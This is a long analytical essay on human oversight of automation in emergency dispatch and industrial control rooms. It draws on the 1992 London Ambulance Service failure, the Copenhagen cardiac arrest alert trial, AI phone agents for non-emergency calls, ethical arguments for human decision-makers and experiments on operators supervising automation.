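Suppose one ambulance is free and two people need it. Anna has a 10 per cent chance of dying if it comes now and 11 per cent if she waits. Ben's chance is 2 per cent if it comes now and 5 per cent if he waits. A rule that puts the sickest patient first would send the ambulance to Anna, who is in more danger, while a rule that aims to save the most lives would send it to Ben, who gains more from prompt help. A third caller has broken her hip and is lying on a cold floor, in great pain but hardly any danger. Even exact risk estimates would not settle how much hours of pain should count against a small chance of death.

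Software that ranks patients reflects a judgment about which needs matter more, even if nobody discussed it. *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting* (Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues, 2019) used Swedish records to predict whether a patient would be admitted to hospital, need critical care or die within two days, and combined the predictions into one score. Whoever sets the weight of each prediction in such a score decides how much a likely hospital stay counts against a small risk of death.

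Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested scores of this general type in a later Swedish trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*. They studied adults whom a dispatch nurse had judged to need a low-priority ambulance at times when there were not enough ambulances for everyone. They randomly assigned patients to be ranked with the help of a risk score or by the usual practice, and looked at who got the first available ambulance. The aim was to send it to patients at high risk of getting worse. This design assumes that those patients should come first, so the trial can test whether scores help nurses find them but not whether that priority is right.

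*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, found five studies of AI that supports dispatch decisions, only one of which was a randomised trial.

### London, 26 October 1992

The London Ambulance Service made the best-known attempt to automate the choice of ambulance more than thirty years ago, when it covered about 600 square miles and took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. Before that, control staff wrote each call on a form, looked up the address in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. An allocator responsible for one part of London picked an ambulance, using radio reports and notes kept for each vehicle, and a colleague telephoned or radioed the crew. This was slow, and staff had to rely on memory to spot two calls about the same accident.

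Managers at the London Ambulance Service wanted a computer to handle nearly all ambulance allocation. Ambulances would transmit their positions, crews would press buttons to report their status, and software would propose the nearest free vehicle. Under the rule described in South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), the call taker could accept the proposal and send the ambulance if it could arrive within 11 minutes. An allocator had to use judgement only if it could not.

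The call takers were technically in the loop, but accepting a proposal was close to a formality because they had almost nothing to check it against. Managers had decided to use only the computer's proposals, removed the paper records and told staff to keep radio conversation to a minimum.

For some months the service had run parts of the system with paper as a backup, and allocators had corrected the system's errors by hand. At 7 a.m. on 26 October the service switched to the full version. On the same day it rearranged the control room, merged three divisions into one covering all of London, and separated the allocators from the radio operators they had worked beside.

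Staff coped while there were few calls. As the morning got busier, the software lost track of more and more ambulances because some crews pressed the wrong button or none, some radio messages did not get through, and some vehicles were in places with poor reception. The software then sent two ambulances to one accident, or sent a distant one instead of a nearer one, which left fewer vehicles for the next patient.

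The problems made each other worse. The software produced messages asking staff to resolve inconsistencies, and unanswered messages generated more, until they slowed the system and scrolled off the screen. People who had waited too long rang again, and the average wait for a call to be answered reached about ten minutes. Frustrated crews pressed the wrong buttons more often or took a different vehicle from the one assigned, which made the data worse. At one point someone cleared the message queue to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance. Some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*.

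On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to choosing ambulances by talking to the nearest station. It kept using the computer to take calls until shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, when the software crashed. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance was sent out. The backup computer did not take over, so staff changed to paper and voice, and because the night was quiet there was little disruption. They still knew how to allocate ambulances themselves, because they had used automatic allocation only briefly and had been working without it again for a week.

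### What the inquiry found

The crash of 4 November was an ordinary fault, but in the collapse of 26 October the computer did what its designers had intended. They had built a system that needed nearly perfect information about every ambulance and gave staff hardly any way to correct it when the information was poor.

The inquiry traced this to decisions managers had made over two years. They had rejected the step-by-step approach of other ambulance services in favour of full automation at once. The project group noted in its minutes that the timetable allowed six months for work that usually took about eighteen, and suppliers who raised concerns were told the date was not negotiable. The contract went to the lowest bidder, a small company that had never built such a system. Staff had trained so long before the start that they had forgotten part of what they learned. Nobody had tested the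 complete system, and it went live with 81 known problems unresolved, two of them classed as severe.

Two days after the collapse, Virginia Bottomley, the Health Secretary, told Parliament that "exceptional circumstances" had caused it (Hansard, 1992), but the inquiry later found that on both days the service carried fewer emergency patients than on an average day that month. The inquiry also found no direct evidence for managers' repeated accusations that ambulance crews had misused the system on purpose, and thought that any misuse could have been only one cause among many.

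It is not clear whether anyone died as a result. *Safety failure*, an account on the website of Cambridge University's computer laboratory, reports a belief, not a finding, that about 20 people died. According to the inquiry, no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death. That does not rule out such deaths, since a coroner would need evidence that a particular patient would have lived if the ambulance had come sooner.

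The inquiry thought the system's principles were sound and recommended building a new one in stages, with automatic allocation by call takers introduced last. It said that until the software was much better and the location data almost perfect, automation should "assist rather than replace the human operators". Satellite positioning has since made ambulances much easier to locate. The London collapse is therefore strong evidence against introducing automatic allocation with bad data and no fallback, but rather weak evidence about what a well-tested system could do now.

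### Copenhagen: a good detector that changed little

The Copenhagen emergency service used software in a more limited role, to help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrests. When someone's heart stops pumping, a caller can keep blood moving by pressing on the patient's chest, but often does so only if the dispatcher recognises the arrest and explains how. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a program that monitored emergency calls and estimated every second how likely an arrest was. If the estimate exceeded a set threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen.

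The trial ran from September 2018 to December 2019. When the program suspected a cardiac arrest, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once. The trial included 5,242 of the calls the program flagged. The main analysis covered the 654 calls in which a national register later confirmed an arrest and which met the other conditions, such as nobody having started chest compressions before the call.

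| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

A difference of 2.6 percentage points in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). On the usual calculation, the figures are consistent with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. Yet across all the calls the program processed, it recognised 85.0 per cent of arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5 per cent.

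The trial's design partly explains this result. The trial included only calls that the program had flagged, and calls that were hard for people often seem to have been hard for the program too. Without an alert, dispatchers recognised 90.5 per cent of the cardiac arrests in the flagged calls. An alert could therefore add at most 9.5 percentage points, but Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial's size around a gain of ten.

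False alerts probably mattered more. Only about 66 in every 10,000 calls concerned a cardiac arrest. The program caught 85 per cent of those, or 56, but it also wrongly flagged 2.6 per cent of the other 9,934 calls, or 258. Only 56 of its 314 alerts, or 18 per cent, were therefore right. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 56 per cent of the time. The program also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher could tell whether an alert was right only by continuing to question the caller.

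That seems to be what they did. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, while those who did not see it took 22 seconds from when it would have appeared.

Blomberg and colleagues calculate that if dispatchers had been required to obey every alert, they would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full emergency response, or about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest. Whether that would have been better depends on who else would have waited for those ambulances. A less demanding use of the alert might have been to prompt dispatchers to ask one more question about the patient's breathing.

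The program is now old, and its error rates are a poor guide to what current speech recognition could do. If a newer one caught as many arrests but wrongly flagged only 0.3 per cent of other calls, about two alerts in three would be right, and dispatchers would have much better reason to act on them. It still matters that a detector's accuracy, measured alone, did not predict what would happen once people used it.

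### AI agents that answer the telephone

Control rooms have since given AI more authority, though mostly over calls where little is at stake. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, surveyed 740 people who work in emergency communications and reports that 42 per cent of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, though "evaluating" may mean only looking at a product. The respondents wanted AI to start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace people.

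In many centres, the same staff answer 911 and a non-emergency line, so a question about parking can occupy someone an emergency caller needs. Fairfax County (2025), which tested an AI system on non-emergency calls, reports that more than 30 per cent of calls to its non-emergency line in 2024 were simple questions or requests for information. Since March 2026, a voice agent in San Diego County has answered a line that gets up to 400,000 calls a year, Government Technology reports. An AI agent in Lake County, Indiana, took more than 35,000 calls in six months, and a member of staff checks its work, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*.

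Norfolk, Virginia, introduced its AI agent for non-emergency calls in September 2026. Staff soon had about a third fewer of these calls to handle, according to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026). The centre's manager thinks this could speed up emergency responses, but WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls* notes that he gave no data showing that it had.

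An AI agent can harmlessly tell a caller how to report overgrown grass, but it must first judge that the call is not an emergency, and nobody approves that judgement. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an agent cut dispatchers' non-emergency load by 56 per cent in a month. Taylor reports in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* that, in its early days, the agent also told some people who had been in car crashes to file a report online, when the county would have sent an officer. The agent transfers callers to a person immediately if they use words such as "breathing" or "fire", but a short list of words is not enough protection, because a caller might say only that her husband has collapsed.

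The crash callers also show why a fall in dispatchers' workload is a poor measure of success, because a call counts as handled if no dispatcher had to take it, even if the caller got the wrong answer or gave up. The number of urgent calls that an agent kept from reaching a dispatcher would be more useful, but the centres have not published it.

Better designs send doubtful calls to people. Britain's Home Office announced in August 2026 that AI would route calls to 101, the police non-emergency number, after pilots in 15 forces. According to the Home Office's *AI to slash 101 wait times and free vital police time*, callers hear how the system has understood them and must accept or reject that interpretation, and the system puts them through to the police if there is any doubt.

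New Orleans uses AI to answer some 911 calls, within very narrow limits. Tyler (2026) explains in *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* that the AI answers only when all operators are busy and a call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. It asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. Any answer except "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a human operator. The AI tells callers who say "yes" that help has been notified and asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have new information.

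A caller reporting a second crash round the corner could still answer "yes" by mistake. But without the AI, that caller would be waiting for someone to pick up, as would the callers behind them, who might be reporting a heart attack. The city has automated one small question and can foresee most of the wrong answers, which makes the system easier to defend than an agent that has to understand anything a caller might say.

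In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, police chief Christopher Ramos writes that the question is "not if AI will enter the dispatch space, but how", and he is optimistic about the answer if people keep supervising it. He is plainly right about answering telephones, but none of the AI agents that answer calls decides which of two patients gets the only ambulance.

### The ethical arguments for a human decision

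In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias started from the idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control it to some degree. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If such an act causes harm, nobody can fairly be blamed, and this is the gap that Pöhler and colleagues want to avoid.

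Responsibility could be traced in London, because programmers had written the rules and the inquiry could name the people who ignored warnings about them. The Copenhagen program is a harder case, since it had learned from recorded calls and nobody could say why it missed a given cardiac arrest. But the service knew roughly how many arrests the program missed. If the service had let it decide alone, the service could have answered for that choice, as a hospital answers for using a blood test with a known error rate. A gap in responsibility remains when nobody could reasonably have looked for the failure. Poorer performance with some accents, a risk Tyler mentions, does not leave such a gap, because a service can test for it beforehand.

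The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used the term in 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a theory of it in 2018. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces that theory to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons.

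*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) summarises the theory's two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned. The tracing condition requires at least one person who can exert control over the system and who bears moral responsibility for what it does. Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. Calvert counts both immediate control, such as a driver's, and the more distant control of designers, regulators and society.

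London's dispatch system met neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition. The software was supposed to send the nearest ambulance but often misidentified which one that was, so it failed to track even the one consideration it was designed to follow. Tracing failed because call takers accepted proposals they could not check, and the managers who had imposed the system did not understand how bad data would affect it. Having one more person click "accept" would not have fixed either problem.

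In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the nearest worker takes the blame despite having had little control over it, and this protects the technology's reputation. Three Mile Island is one of her examples. The London managers' complaints about their crews fit the same pattern. A warning system like Copenhagen's, which stored the time of every alert and whether the dispatcher ignored it, could also produce it. If a patient died after an ignored alert, that record would look damning, even though more than four in five alerts were false.

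A different argument is that machines lack moral judgement altogether. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made this argument about weapons in a 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, which needs abilities they think machines cannot have, such as moral imagination. They added that even a machine that always chose as well as a person would not be choosing for the right reasons.

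The first part applies quite well to dispatch. The woman with the broken hip may mention that her disabled son is alone upstairs and cannot reach his medicine. A dispatcher can see at once that this changes her place in the queue, even if no rule covers it. Software may get better at noticing such things, and trials could test whether it does. The second part is less persuasive here, because a patient mainly needs a suitable ambulance, and it is hard to see why she should wait longer so that a person can send it for the right reasons.

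### Replies, and what each argument requires

People can settle many value questions before any call comes in. A health authority could decide in public how to weigh pain against danger, and the sickest patient against the one who would benefit most, just as engineers choose in advance which circuits to disconnect during load shedding. Liu and Xu want a human to have the last word in high-risk decisions. But they want society to set the priorities beforehand for driverless cars that must choose whom to protect in a crash, which implies that setting rules in advance can also be a form of human control. Publishing the rules also lets people object to them, which they can't do with a tired dispatcher's private judgement.

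Human dispatchers are also inconsistent. In London, crews and stations had been deciding for themselves which ambulance to send, and managers hoped that an "absolutely objective and impartial" computer would stop this. The inquiry thought them naive to expect a computer to change people's habits, but their complaint was still reasonable, because two patients with the same symptoms should not get different treatment depending on who picked up the telephone. However, software that consistently sends ambulances where they can reach the most people quickly will leave the same outlying districts waiting longest every day.

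Elish's point can also be used to argue against having a human decider. If the human only confirms what the software proposes, their involvement may give people someone to blame without helping the patient. Legal liability raises further questions, but it is morally unfair to hold people responsible for a decision unless they had the information, time and authority to make a different one.

| Argument | What it requires |
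|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Somebody accountable who understood the system's limits and could have refused to use it |
| Meaningful human control: tracing | Somebody accountable, who may work in design, management or operation |
| Meaningful human control: tracking | A system that responds to the reasons that matter, with a person on shift where software cannot detect them |
| Moral crumple zone | Real authority and information for whoever will take the blame |
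| Machines lack moral judgement | A person at the moment of decision, at least in cases that the rules did not foresee |

Most of these arguments require an accountable person, but not one who takes part in each dispatch. Only the last argument, and in some cases the one about tracking, requires a dispatcher at the moment of decision. That need is weakest when a patient is in cardiac arrest and the nearest crew is two minutes away, because almost no further information would change the decision and every second spent on approval does harm. It is much stronger in the low-priority queue, where patients may wait long enough for someone to ring back, hear about the son upstairs and change the order.

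For that to work, the dispatcher needs to see why the software ranked the patients as it did, and must be free to move a patient up without first justifying it to a manager. Staffing matters at least as much. A dispatcher with sixty people in the queue will not ring them back, and will send ambulances in the order shown on the screen.

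## Experiments on operators who supervise automation

A dispatcher with sixty people in the queue has the authority to change the order but hardly any time to do so. Yet the operational argument for keeping people in control rooms assumes that a person watching an automatic system will notice when it goes wrong and can then take over. Psychologists have tested this assumption in simulators for decades. Many of their experiments suggest that people are poor backups for automation that rarely fails, but researchers disagree about how far this applies to trained professionals.

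### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the assumption is weak. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. Many of the remaining tasks arise only when something has failed. The operators therefore keep the hardest part of the job without the routine work that used to prepare them for it.

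Operators also lose manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around the target. The fine timing fades without use, so someone who has watched a controller for years may perform like a beginner when taking over. The operator then has trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the corrections. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

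Diagnosis also suffers, because people recall best what they use often, and an operator needs to know the plant's current state as well as how it works in general. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly from a machine doesn't have that time. She also reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The same concern now applies to the two valves at Yokkaichi.

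Monitoring an automated system is no easier than taking over from it. According to research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore rely on alarms, but somebody still has to notice when the alarms fail, as they did in Ohio in 2003. Having operators write down readings helps little, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controllers can also hide faults. If a tank starts to leak, for example, a level controller will close the outlet valve slightly to compensate. The level looks normal until the valve is fully shut, then begins to fall.

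Bainbridge's most radical point is that monitoring a computer's decisions is an impossible task for a person. The owner installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can judge only whether it looks acceptable. Bainbridge goes a little too far, because an operator may know something the computer does not, such as that a fitter is working on a pump. Operators can also judge results, such as the purity of a product, without being able to reproduce the decisions behind them. But both require a source of information other than the computer.

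### What happens after the automation fails

*Ironies of Automation* argues from experience and earlier studies and reports no experiment of its own. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues tested its central claim with a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They counted automation as higher in degree if it covered later stages of a decision, which run from gathering information to carrying out the action, or did more of the work within a stage.

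Most of the experiments did not report the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis compares rankings. For each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. The measure they used, Kendall's tau, is in its simplest form:

τ = (A − D) / N

Here N is the number of pairs of conditions, A is the number of pairs in which the result was higher with more automation, and D is the number in which it was lower. Three degrees of automation make three pairs. If the result was higher with more automation in two of them and lower in the third, τ is 1/3. A value of +1 means every increase in automation raised the result, and −1 means every increase lowered it.

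| Measure | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work and tended to reduce workload, but it left people with less situation awareness, meaning knowledge of what the process and the automation are doing, and less able to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The case for autonomy tends to rely on the first row of the table, as in the review by Pöhler and colleagues.

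The losses were greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the average was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves remember the situation better and can continue by hand when the automation stops. If taking over matters, they advise keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions. On this view, software that ranks alarms does less harm to operators' ability to take over than software that sets the valves. The researchers also found no safe middle level, since every increase in automation seemed to bring some loss.

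These figures show the direction of the effect but not its size. An operator who needs two extra seconds after a failure and one who wrecks the plant could produce the same tau. The −0.90 comes from at most six experiments, and only nine of the 18 measured performance after a breakdown. Fourteen of the 18 used students, who learned the task for the experiment and had no old skill to lose. Their losses come from poor awareness during the experiment and not from years without practice, so the experiments may understate the problem in a plant that has run automatically for a decade. On the other hand, licensed operators know their plants far better than students know a laboratory task.

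### A test with licensed nuclear crews

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the lumberjack effect would appear among professionals. They had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so data from simple tasks cannot predict how people will perform in a plant. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports their experiment in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected changes in workload and in performance after a failure did not appear.

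Three of the four people who wrote the meta-analysis helped write the reply. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object mainly that the simulated failures were in the plant, whereas the lumberjack effect concerns automation that itself stops or gives wrong instructions. The computer support guided crews through tests of a pressure relief system. In the "failure" trials, a valve in that system did not close, but the guidance software kept working.

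They also point out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and performance during failures. The measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, a real difference could have gone undetected. The operators' ratings of their own difficulty staying in touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect.

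The first objection is decisive for anyone who wants a person to back up the machine. The experiment still has value, because valves stick more often than good guidance software fails, and it is reassuring that more automation did not make crews worse at handling a stuck valve. The reply also does not show that professionals suffer the full effect. Wickens and colleagues accept that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they call the question open. The dispute has since widened to include what should count as a failure of automation.

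Other studies have not settled how automation affects operators' awareness. Qing Tao and colleagues (2021) compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for a nuclear plant. With the more automated versions, operators performed well and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell, whereas Jamieson and Skraaning's crews became more aware. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) report that some studies of partly automated cars found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the system on, while others did not.

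### Approving each step or watching

*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) compares operators in the loop with operators on the loop. Students each worked alone on a nuclear simulator while the computer carried out most of an emergency procedure. In one condition the computer waited for their consent, and in the other it continued unless they intervened.

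The students rated their time pressure at 19 out of 100 on average when the computer waited for their approval, and 28 when it went ahead by itself. Their overall workload did not differ reliably, but they reacted about a fifth faster to a second task when they did not have to approve every step. Approving each step lets people set the pace but takes some of their attention from other tasks. This may help an operator running one procedure and hinder one watching several units. The experiment measured workload, trust and attention, so it does not show which group would have caught a wrong step sooner.

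### Ninety-two people and a formaldehyde plant

Software that only gives advice should avoid the worst of the trade-off, because the person still decides. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of such software, led from the Politecnico di Torino, on a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few staff. Each had an hour of training and then an hour to deal with three emergencies.

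| Group | Alarms | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | On paper |
| 2 | Ranked by importance | On paper |
| 3 | Ranked by importance | On screen |
| 4 | Ranked by importance | On screen, with advice from an AI system |

The plant had 80 alarms. In the easiest emergency, a pressure controller failed and the participant had to work a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the valve failed, and the participant had to discover this and switch to a backup. In the third, both a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water failed. For the fourth group, the AI system identified the root cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded and summarised how to respond.

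Ranking the alarms produced the clearest gain. The first group, which had no ranking, tried one alarm after another, opened more screens than necessary and took longer to respond than the other groups. Ranking automated only the first two stages and left the choice of action to the participant.

The AI advice had a more mixed reception. Many participants preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to follow a procedure in full. Others tried to follow both, but gave up on the AI when they thought the two conflicted. Some who followed the AI skipped important steps and failed to solve the problem. As at Überlingen, people had two sources of instructions and no settled rule about which took priority.

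Amazu and colleagues conclude that operators should rely on their own judgement first and ask for the AI's suggestion only if they cannot solve the problem. This guards against automation bias, but people will then ask for help late, after they have used up the time an early warning gave them. The paper reports observations and does not compare the groups' results statistically, so it cannot show which order works better. A fair test would give half the participants the suggestion at once and the other half only on request, and would make some suggestions wrong.

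Small design details did as much harm as the AI. The button that closed a window and the one that shut down the plant were both blue, and one participant shut down the plant by mistake. In the third emergency, a supervisor told participants by telephone to focus only on the reactor alarm, but none managed to while other alarms were sounding. Trained operators might have done better, but the instruction was simple and the participants had just heard it.

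Abbas, Amazu and colleagues used data from the same simulator in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) to build a model that predicts whether an operator will cope with an upset. The model uses records of the process and of participants' actions to infer conditions that can't be observed directly, such as whether someone is in control of events. Its predictions were right 95.8 per cent of the time, but the value of that result depends on how many participants coped. If 90 per cent did, a program that always predicted success would be right 90 per cent of the time. A reliable version could call a colleague before an operator asked for help, but the assessment of whether a human is fit to supervise the automation would then depend partly on the automation itself.

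### Advice that people accept too easily

Participants in Turin often ignored the AI, and the dispatchers in Copenhagen seem to have given its alerts little weight. In other experiments, people accepted AI advice too readily. For a doctoral thesis at the University of Munich, Zelun Tony Zhang gave lay users simple decisions with AI recommendations. They were most likely to adopt wrong recommendations when the decision was hard and after they had used the AI repeatedly. Those are the conditions in which an independent check would be most useful in a control room. Explaining the recommendations is a common remedy, but it has had mixed results.

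A different design gives people information early and leaves the conclusion to them. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested this with 32 airline pilots in a realistic setting, using an AI system that supported them continuously instead of presenting only a finished answer. The pilots thought more about matters the system had no information about, and they decided faster when it also gave recommendations. Many of their comments favoured help with gathering information quickly. This agrees with Onnasch and colleagues' distinction between analysing a situation and choosing the action, though the pilots' experiment concerned good decisions, not recovery after the support had failed.

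Adding a person to a good AI often lowers its accuracy. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* attributes some of this loss to people's need to contribute, which leads them to change correct decisions.

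A person who is better at a task can presumably also tell when the AI is wrong, which would explain the pattern. This weakens the case for keeping a human as backup, because owners automate a decision when the machine has become better at it. But an average of this kind mostly counts mistakes without weighing their severity. Owners might accept many small unnecessary interventions for the sake of one that prevents an explosion.

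### When a veto reduces the losses

A short calculation shows how much weight the cost of a mistake can bear. Suppose a machine makes a wrong decision with probability p, and each uncorrected error costs L. Without a person, the expected loss per decision is pL. Now add an operator who can veto decisions, catches a share c of the errors and wrongly overrides a share f of the good decisions, at a cost of l each time. The expected loss becomes:

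p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)f·l

The veto helps if this is less than pL, which simplifies to:

p·c·L > (1 − p)·f·l

The left side is the loss the operator prevents by catching errors, and the right side is the loss the operator causes by overriding good decisions. For example, let p = 0.001, c = 0.6 and f = 0.005. In 100,000 decisions the machine makes 100 errors, of which the operator catches 60. The operator also overrides about 500 of the 99,900 good decisions. The veto therefore reduces total loss only if an uncaught error causes more than about 8.3 times as much loss as a needless override.

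| Machine's error rate, p | Share of errors caught, c | Share of good decisions overridden, f | The veto pays if L/l is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 8.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 83 |
| 0.0001 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 167 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.0005 | 0.83 |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. If the machine becomes ten times better and the operator does not change, the veto is worth having only if the difference in harm is ten times as large. If the operator also becomes less watchful because errors are rare, the difference must be larger still.

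The condition can also be written as L/l > [(1 − p)/p] × (f/c), so the operator affects it only through the ratio f/c. An operator who trusts the machine more will catch fewer errors and override fewer good decisions. If both rates halve, the threshold stays the same and the operator has less effect. Urging operators to be more sceptical has the same weakness, because it raises both rates. The veto becomes more worthwhile only when operators get better at telling bad decisions from good ones, and for that they need information the machine has not already used.

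The two losses differ greatly between control rooms. When an operator at Yokkaichi needlessly switches off the AI, the plant wastes some steam, so l is small and the veto is easy to justify. When a pilot flies against a collision avoidance command while the other pilot complies, a needless override can do as much harm as an error by the machine. L and l are then about equal, and the veto fails the test unless pilots are extremely good at recognising errors. At Three Mile Island, operators overrode a correct automatic decision, and half the core melted.

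If a person has to approve every decision, the delay adds a loss d to each one, and the right side becomes (1 − p)·f·l + d. With the original rates, an L of 1,000 and an l of 10, the operator prevents a loss of 0.60 per decision but causes a loss of 0.05 through needless overrides. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if d is less than 0.55. During a cascading failure on a power grid, d would be far higher.

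Averages can also mislead. Suppose 90 of the 100 errors each cause 1 unit of harm, the other 10 each cause 100, and a needless override causes 1. The average error causes 10.9 units, which is above the threshold of 8.3, so the veto appears worthwhile. But if the 60 errors the operator catches are all minor, the veto prevents 60 units of harm and causes about 500. Something like this is quite likely in practice, because a false reading can both cause the machine's worst errors and hide them from the operator. An owner who wants to justify a human check should therefore estimate c separately for the errors that could kill someone.

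### What operators want

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought operators valued their skill partly because it assured them that they could take over, and that without it their job was very boring but carried great responsibility.

More recent surveys show that operators' attitudes to autonomy vary. Flegel, Wessel and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomy and Safety*, questioned control-room operators in emergency response, public utilities and maritime traffic. Most scored high on affinity for technology, the tendency to seek out and explore technical systems, though scores varied more in maritime traffic. Their opinion of autonomy depended more on whether they wanted novel solutions than on whether they thought it would add safety. Four of the five researchers, including Pöhler,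 later wrote the 2025 review, which describes operators as fairly willing to give up routine tasks. Operators may really be willing, but the survey suggests that managers should not take this as a professional judgement that autonomy is safe.

Ships' officers are more doubtful. More than 8,000 Norwegian bridge officers answered a survey in 2023. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, who studied their attitudes, told Norwegian SciTech News of "strong scepticism, almost mistrust" that autonomous ships would improve safety. Officers may see dangers that designers miss, but they also have jobs and a professional identity to protect. Neither survey can show how well its respondents would take over from a machine.

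### Simulators, manual shifts and drills

The usual remedy for lost skill is practice on a simulator. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to have simulators for operators' tests and regular retraining, according to *Novices as models of expert operators*. In its standard for these simulators, the American Nuclear Society observes that many plants now run so steadily that licensed operators get less experience from the plant itself, which makes the simulator more important. Bainbridge had predicted this "final irony", that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

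The experiments probably understate what such training can do. None of the 18 in the meta-analysis let participants experience an automation failure during training, although earlier work had found that experiencing one changes how people use the automation. But a simulator reproduces only the faults its designers know about. For other faults, Bainbridge recommended practising general strategies for diagnosis. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

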